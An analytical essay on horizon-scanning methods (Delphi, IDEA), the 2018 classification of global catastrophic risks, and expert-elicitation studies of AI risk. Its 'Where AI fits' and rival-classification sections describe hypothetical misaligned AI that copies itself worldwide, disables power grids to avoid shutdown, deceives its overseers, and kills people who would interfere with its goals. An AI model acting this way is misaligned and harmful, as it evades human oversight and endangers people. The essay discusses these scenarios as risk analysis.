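Harold Sackman objected more broadly in his 1975 book *Delphi Critique* that the technique confuses opinion with systematic prediction, produces false precision and gives people too much confidence in the result.

In 2017, Wintle and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that methods such as trend analysis will probably be better at predicting precisely defined events with past data. They were only trying to structure a group's judgement about complex futures that lack neat data. Delphi had done better than ordinary meetings in other studies, and they believed its benefits would carry over to horizon scanning.

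The 2020 paper makes a stronger defence, saying that structured methods have outperformed prediction markets and citing a review of a long-running Delphi exercise on health care in which 14 of 18 predictions were accurate. But the later COVID-19 replication study found that IDEA had no advantage over a prediction market.

Leaving the final lists unranked is a good answer to the charge of false precision. The charge of confusing opinion with prediction is harder to answer, because the evidence for Delphi and IDEA comes mostly from questions whose answers can be checked, and whether an issue is suitable can't be checked in that way. Preferring a structured discussion to an unstructured one is still reasonable, but that doesn't show that the resulting list is a good guide to the future.

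*Trouble on the horizon*, a review of research on invasive species, argues that surveys of priority issues are not in themselves horizon scanning, which works best after a systematic study of the forces driving change. The bioengineering scans instead started from what participants submitted, and in 2020 underlying forces such as climate change and research funding emerged only from the workshop discussion.

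### Why the lists do not rank importance

Both scans selected for novelty, so they deliberately left out some of the most serious risks. The 2017 group dropped extreme risks from small groups with malicious intent because people in the field already discussed them widely. It dropped other issues because they were too broad, or too improbable and far off. Wintle and colleagues state that the list doesn't reflect what they think matters most, and that improbable, far-off issues can be good subjects for a scan.

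Either list can omit a serious, familiar danger and include a modest new one, so a government that used it to decide how to divide its biosecurity budget would be misusing it.

Selecting for novelty is also difficult. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland say that, in their experience, participants drift towards issues that are important but well known. The 2020 figures support this, since on average 69% of participants had already heard of the issues on the final list, barely less than the 71% for the shortlist. However, those participants were specialists, and policymakers may have been much less familiar with the same issues.

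### What has happened since

Several of the 2017 issues have materialised. Human genome editing, in the under-five-years group, did so in November 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. The 2020 paper gives the date as late 2019, but Kemp and colleagues corrected this in a 2024 reprint. Improved photosynthesis has also advanced. The 2020 paper cites a study in which engineered plants produced about 20% more biomass in the field.

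The 2017 scan correctly identified platform technologies for pandemics as important but placed their greatest impact too late, more than ten years away. Within three years, developers were adapting platforms built for influenza, SARS and Ebola to make COVID-19 vaccines.

The forecast about AI-based laboratory software has held up well. OpenAI announced in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) that it had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to the accompanying paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system designed and ran the experiments, interpreted the data and came up with new hypotheses. It cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40% compared with the best previous method. This is close to what the 2017 paper described, and it happened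 within the five-to-ten-year window.

Such laboratories are still unusual. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, found that laboratory robots were not widespread and that even advanced laboratories typically needed human help. But Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on robots and AI running experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy.

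Teran's findings are also relevant to a prediction in the 2020 list that machine learning would, within five years, make it much easier to design proteins for a chosen function. AI tools have advanced protein design considerably, but the enzymes they generate don't always work and are often less efficient than natural ones.

These successes are weaker evidence than they look. Scientists had already edited human embryos before the 2017 scan came out, so the subject was very likely to stay important. Examples chosen afterwards also favour issues that made news. Small-scale drug making, on both lists, had produced "few tangible results" by 2020, although the first scan had listed it among issues expected to matter only after 2027.

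### Later scans and the missing scorecard

The 2017 paper suggested repeating the scan about every two years, and the 2020 paper described plans for one every three. No third scan in the series seems to have appeared, but related ones have. Kemp prepared a World Health Organization scan of research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which identified 15 priorities, according to CSER. *Emerging trends and technologies* (Kemp, Ilchmann and colleagues, 2022) lists 15 developments that could affect global health over the next two decades. Teran's scan, which drew on 21 experts, looks only about three years ahead, and a follow-up came out within months. The short horizon and quick follow-up may suit the current pace of AI better than a list meant to last a decade.

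Nobody appears to have checked systematically whether the issues in either bioengineering scan came about. A reviewer of the 2020 paper asked which of the 2017 issues had come into effect, and Kemp and colleagues replied that a full answer would need its own method and article.

Wintle and colleagues describe how Sutherland and others did this for an earlier conservation scan. Sutherland's group reviewed what had happened to 15 issues identified in 2009, counted mentions in journals and the news, and had people score how much each issue's importance had changed. Five issues had clearly grown, including microplastics and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. When researchers questioned conservation organisations in 2010, 77% had not heard of the microplastics issue, so the scan had found something most of its intended users had missed.

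A count of successes is still hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the important developments that a scan missed. The 2020 scan allows another comparison, because its organisers published the scores for all 83 issues. Independent judges could rate how each issue has developed, without knowing which ones made the final list. If they rate the final 20 no higher than the other 63, the scoring and the workshop added little to the original suggestions.

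## The 2018 classification of global catastrophic risks and the place of AI

The issues listed in a horizon scan have little in common, and it is often unclear how any of them could lead to a worldwide disaster. While at CSER, Wintle also worked on a way to describe how this could happen. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by how they would unfold, regardless of what triggers them. Shahar Avin of CSER was the corresponding author, and the other co-authors were Julius Weitzdörfer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Sutherland and the astronomer Martin Rees. The paper doesn't list each author's contribution.

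Most earlier research had traced how a single event, such as a nuclear war, could lead to mass death. Avin and colleagues ask which critical system fails, how the failure spreads worldwide, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. Their main example is a large asteroid.

| Dimension | Main groups | Asteroid example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological, sociotechnological | Without sunlight, the food system fails |
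| Global spread | Natural global processes, human-made networks, replicators | A dust cloud spreads around the world |
| Prevention or mitigation failure | Individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutional | Nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid |

A critical system is any system or process that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) proposed a rival scheme and counted 45 critical systems in Avin and colleagues' 2018 paper. The systems are grouped from lower to higher levels. The lower levels include cells and organs, and people die quickly if these stop working. Higher-level systems, such as farming and health care, keep the population at its present size. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the systems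 overlap. Ocean acidity, for example, is hard to separate from the carbon cycle.

Spread is a separate dimension because a local failure, such as one region's lost harvest, falls far short of a global catastrophe. One mechanism of spread is replicators, which copy themselves and can be biological (a virus), digital (a computer worm) or cultural (an ideology). Mechanisms can also combine, as when a virus travels through airports.

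The third dimension covers human failings, from one person's short-term thinking to weak international enforcement. The paper's example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, and people moved between the industry and its regulator.

Later evidence casts doubt on another of the paper's examples. Avin and colleagues suggest studying past collapses to identify critical systems, and cite Easter Island, where people supposedly ruined their food supply by cutting down too many palms for canoes. In 2024, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and others reported in *Nature* that the genomes of 15 former islanders were inconsistent with a population crash in the 1600s. The 2024 reprint of the classification repeats the old account. The classification doesn't depend on this example, but learning from past collapses requires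 accurate history.

### The tables and the case for alternative foods

The paper's first table is a grid of critical systems against spread mechanisms. Avin and colleagues placed eight hypothetical scenarios on it:

- asteroid impact
- volcanic super-eruption
- natural pandemic
- ecosystem collapse
- nuclear war
- bioengineered pathogen
- weaponised artificial intelligence
- geoengineering termination shock, the rapid warming that could follow if a project to cool the planet suddenly stopped

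They coloured each cell by how many scenarios fell in it, from grey for none to red for three or more. A second table uses the same grid for six ways of reducing risk: asteroid deflection, digital resilience, growing food without photosynthesis, limiting human contact in a pandemic, nuclear disarmament, and restricting the spread of risky technologies.

The classification is most useful for showing that asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear wars, despite their very different causes, could all block sunlight for years and starve people far from the original disaster. A food source that doesn't need sunlight would help in all three cases, but specialists who each study one hazard could easily undervalue it.

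Later research supports looking across hazards in this way. *No Place to Hide?* reviewed which places could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe and found that food self-sufficiency was among the most common sources of resilience. It also found that no place is resilient against everything, and that some protections conflict with others.

### Why the tables do not settle priorities

A red cell means that several scenarios could damage the same system in the same way, but the damage may be unlikely, or impossible to prevent at a reasonable cost. Avin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a measure's relevance to several risks is only a reason to study it more closely.

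Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a sunlight-blocking disaster this century is 0.001% from an asteroid, 0.01% from a super-eruption and 1% from nuclear war, and that each would kill the same number of people. If alternative foods would prevent 30% of the deaths in every case, their expected benefit is:

0.3 × (0.001% + 0.01% + 1%) ≈ 0.30%

Nuclear war accounts for about 99% of that benefit. A disarmament treaty that cut the chance of nuclear war by 40% would score 0.40%, although it addresses only one of the three scenarios. Taking costs into account could reverse the ranking again.

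The colours also depend on how one divides the scenarios. Splitting nuclear war into accidental and deliberate war would add to the count without making the world more dangerous.

Adding probabilities to the classification would be difficult, because experts disagree about them and don't always estimate the same thing. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, contrast the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes with an estimate Mani co-wrote of up to 1 in 6 this century. But Ord was estimating the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, while the higher figure is for an eruption big enough to threaten civilisation. That difference could explain most of the gap.

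### Why the third dimension never became a table

The two tables cover critical systems and spread, but leave out failures of prevention. Avin and colleagues explain that adding these would split each scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that began because a government neglected animal disease surveillance might harm the same systems and spread in the same ways as one that began with a laboratory accident, even though the policies that could have prevented them are quite different.

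The table would also be large. Even with only the three broad groups of spread mechanism and the four levels of failure, 45 critical systems would produce 540 cells.

This is a serious omission, because a government can often do more about its own failures than about how dust or viruses travel. It also limits the paper's second proposed use, as an index of which experts to call on when a new danger appears. Without the third dimension, the tables are much more useful for finding the relevant natural scientists than the relevant lawyers or psychologists. The omission matters less for a third use, looking for neglected combinations of system and spread.

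### Where AI fits

The paper's text mentions AI only once, listing "accidents in or weaponisation of advanced artificial intelligence" among the "more speculative" scenarios. The table includes weaponised AI but not AI accidents.

Besides weapons, whose users intend harm, researchers also worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and operators never intended. Such a system could copy itself onto computers around the world and disable power grids to stop people from shutting it down. The first two dimensions can describe this scenario, because a power grid is a sociotechnological system and a program that copies itself is a digital replicator spreading through human-made networks. The paper already describes a cyberattack, sped up by a computer worm, that disrupts health services, mines and power plants.

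AI fits the classification less well in other respects. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system pursuing a goal could look for the weakest target and switch to another if people blocked it, so it would have no fixed place on the grid. The third dimension would cover a regulator that was too close to the industry, or a company that skimped on testing to beat a rival. But it covers only human failings, and an AI system that deceived its overseers would itself be part of the reason they failed to stop it.

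The six risk-reduction strategies have a similar gap, since none of them is about making AI systems do what their developers intend. Digital resilience would still help against both kinds of AI danger, and restricting risky technologies would help keep AI weapons from spreading.

AI can also make other scenarios on the list more likely. If a faulty AI warning system started a nuclear war, the event would fall under nuclear war in the table. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists AI as a "transformative process" among the underrepresented drivers of global risk. AI in military decision-making is one of the five risks in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). Maas (2023) writes that military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe indirectly, even through intelligence-gathering or logistics. A single entry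 for AI therefore probably understates its contribution to the total risk.

Gradual harm is also hard to classify in the grid. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with one that builds through many smaller, connected disruptions. The grid can record several damaged systems, but not the order in which they fail or how one failure makes the next more likely.

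More specialised schemes divide AI risk further. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different catastrophes dominate at different stages of AI development and need different safety measures. More categories don't necessarily mean better explanations, however, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still found a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could become a catastrophic threat.

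### Rival classifications

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only human extinction, and they classify risks by how people might stop them. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction from a given risk is:

p = c × g × e

The chance of extinction, p, is the product of three probabilities: the chance c that the risk causes a catastrophe, the chance g that the catastrophe becomes global, and the chance e that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 1%, p is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any of the three halves p, so cutting e by half a percentage point lowers p as much as cutting c by ten percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that one should look for the probability that is easiest to halve, and that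 a large budget should usually cover all three layers of defence because returns diminish in each.

"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" includes a misaligned AI system among its examples. The system learns rapidly in a way nobody foresaw, then kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. The paper classes this as an "unseen" risk in origin, because the people responsible don't know of the danger. The catastrophe grows by "leverage", meaning in a few large steps, and reaches everyone through "agency", meaning that something is deliberately trying to reach them. The 2018 scheme has no category for agency, which matters because a deliberate actor can anticipate where survivors will hide.

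The "unseen" label is now out of date. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose it in 2020 because they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. They class harm that people foresee but don't intend as an accident, so "accident" now seems the better label. The change matters because their remedies for accidents include failsafe designs, insurance and giving up technologies that are too accident-prone.

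They regard the two schemes as complementary, which seems right. The 2018 grid is better for finding a weak point that several hazards share, while the three layers are better for deciding what to do about a particular hazard, because disasters that damage the same system in the same way can need different remedies, as natural and engineered pandemics do.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas object to starting with hazards. Beard and Hobson (2024) explain in *An Anthology of Global Risk* that the three give more attention to vulnerabilities, which make people susceptible to harm, and exposures, which bring hazards and vulnerabilities together. Sundaram and Mani describe a study that applied this idea and found that modest volcanic eruptions could have global effects if they hit places where shipping lanes and undersea cables converge. The only eruptions the 2018 table lists are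 super-eruptions, so it could miss this danger even though it includes relevant critical systems.

According to Beard and Hobson, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call the wider field's original "techno-utopian" approach elitist and methodologically limited, and want more democratic methods that treat risks as complex systems. Beard and Hobson think the 2018 scheme partly addresses these criticisms because it covers more than individual hazards. It does less to make the methods democratic, since six researchers chose the scenarios and their plan for improving the scheme relied on more experts.

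### The plan to fill in the scheme

Avin and colleagues wanted specialists in each system, spread mechanism and type of prevention to write short summaries of the evidence. Editors would then combine these in a shared online collection, and horizon scans could help keep it up to date. The plan drew on the kind of group elicitation that Wintle and Sutherland specialised in.

There is little sign that anyone carried out the original plan. The 2024 reprint did not update the text, and Sundaram and Mani, who work at CSER, describe several similar later studies but no completed version. The most similar project may be TERRA, a tool that uses crowdsourcing and machine learning to collect research on catastrophic risks. Four of the six people behind the 2018 scheme helped create it, but Wintle did not. TERRA gathers publications, whereas the original plan was for experts to explain what the evidence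 meant.

Short written summaries were more realistic than a full numerical version. Asking how likely each of the eight scenarios is to disrupt each of 45 systems through each of three kinds of spread would take 1,080 questions. At the IDEA guide's limit of 20 questions a day, that would take 54 days of meetings, and hardly any of the answers could be checked.

### Using IDEA to estimate AI risk

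Researchers have since applied IDEA to a much narrower AI problem. In March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* noted that little had been written on expert elicitation for AI risk. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that they had used the protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals and hostile states carry out cyberattacks. Wintle is not one of the co-authors, many of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

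They modelled nine types of attack, from simple phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year from four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change for one type of attack if AI could solve increasingly difficult security test problems.

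According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts use IDEA's four-step format for each estimate. A model can have dozens of factors, and each factor needs estimates at five levels of AI capability, so the experts work separately over a long period.

The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combined the distributions, rather than averaging the experts' bounds. When two experts disagree sharply, the combined distribution has two peaks, so the disagreement stays visible.

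The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the test problems got harder. For the other attack types, the researchers used language models instead of the human panel and had one human expert check for implausible answers. Compared with people, the models gave similar probabilities but often lower quantities, and their answers expressed more certainty.

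In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. This caution makes sense because the formula multiplies four factors, which compounds any errors in them. If AI raises each factor by half, expected damage rises about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), but if experts estimate each factor at twice its true value, the estimate of expected damage is 16 times too high.

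### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, which used the Delphi technique to survey 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how severe each risk in their own area would be over the next five years, first with no new safety measures and then with "pragmatic" ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of the paper's many authors. Wintle is not named as an author or participant, though some participants stayed anonymous.

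The table gives the average probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The study separates weapons from dangerous capabilities, which can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The 2018 table included only weaponised AI, but the study's experts considered the two categories about equally dangerous and thought misalignment far too likely to leave out. The 2018 wording was a joint statement, so neither it nor the later change in expert opinion shows what Wintle herself now thinks about AI.

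The percentages include smaller disasters than the term "global catastrophic risk" usually covers. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone passed the financial threshold. A common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments using a threshold of that size produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap between the two sets of estimates may therefore come from their different definitions of catastrophe.

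The categories also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice. The averages summarise what the experts believe, with no check on how well calibrated the experts are. Test questions about AI developments due within a year could have provided that check.
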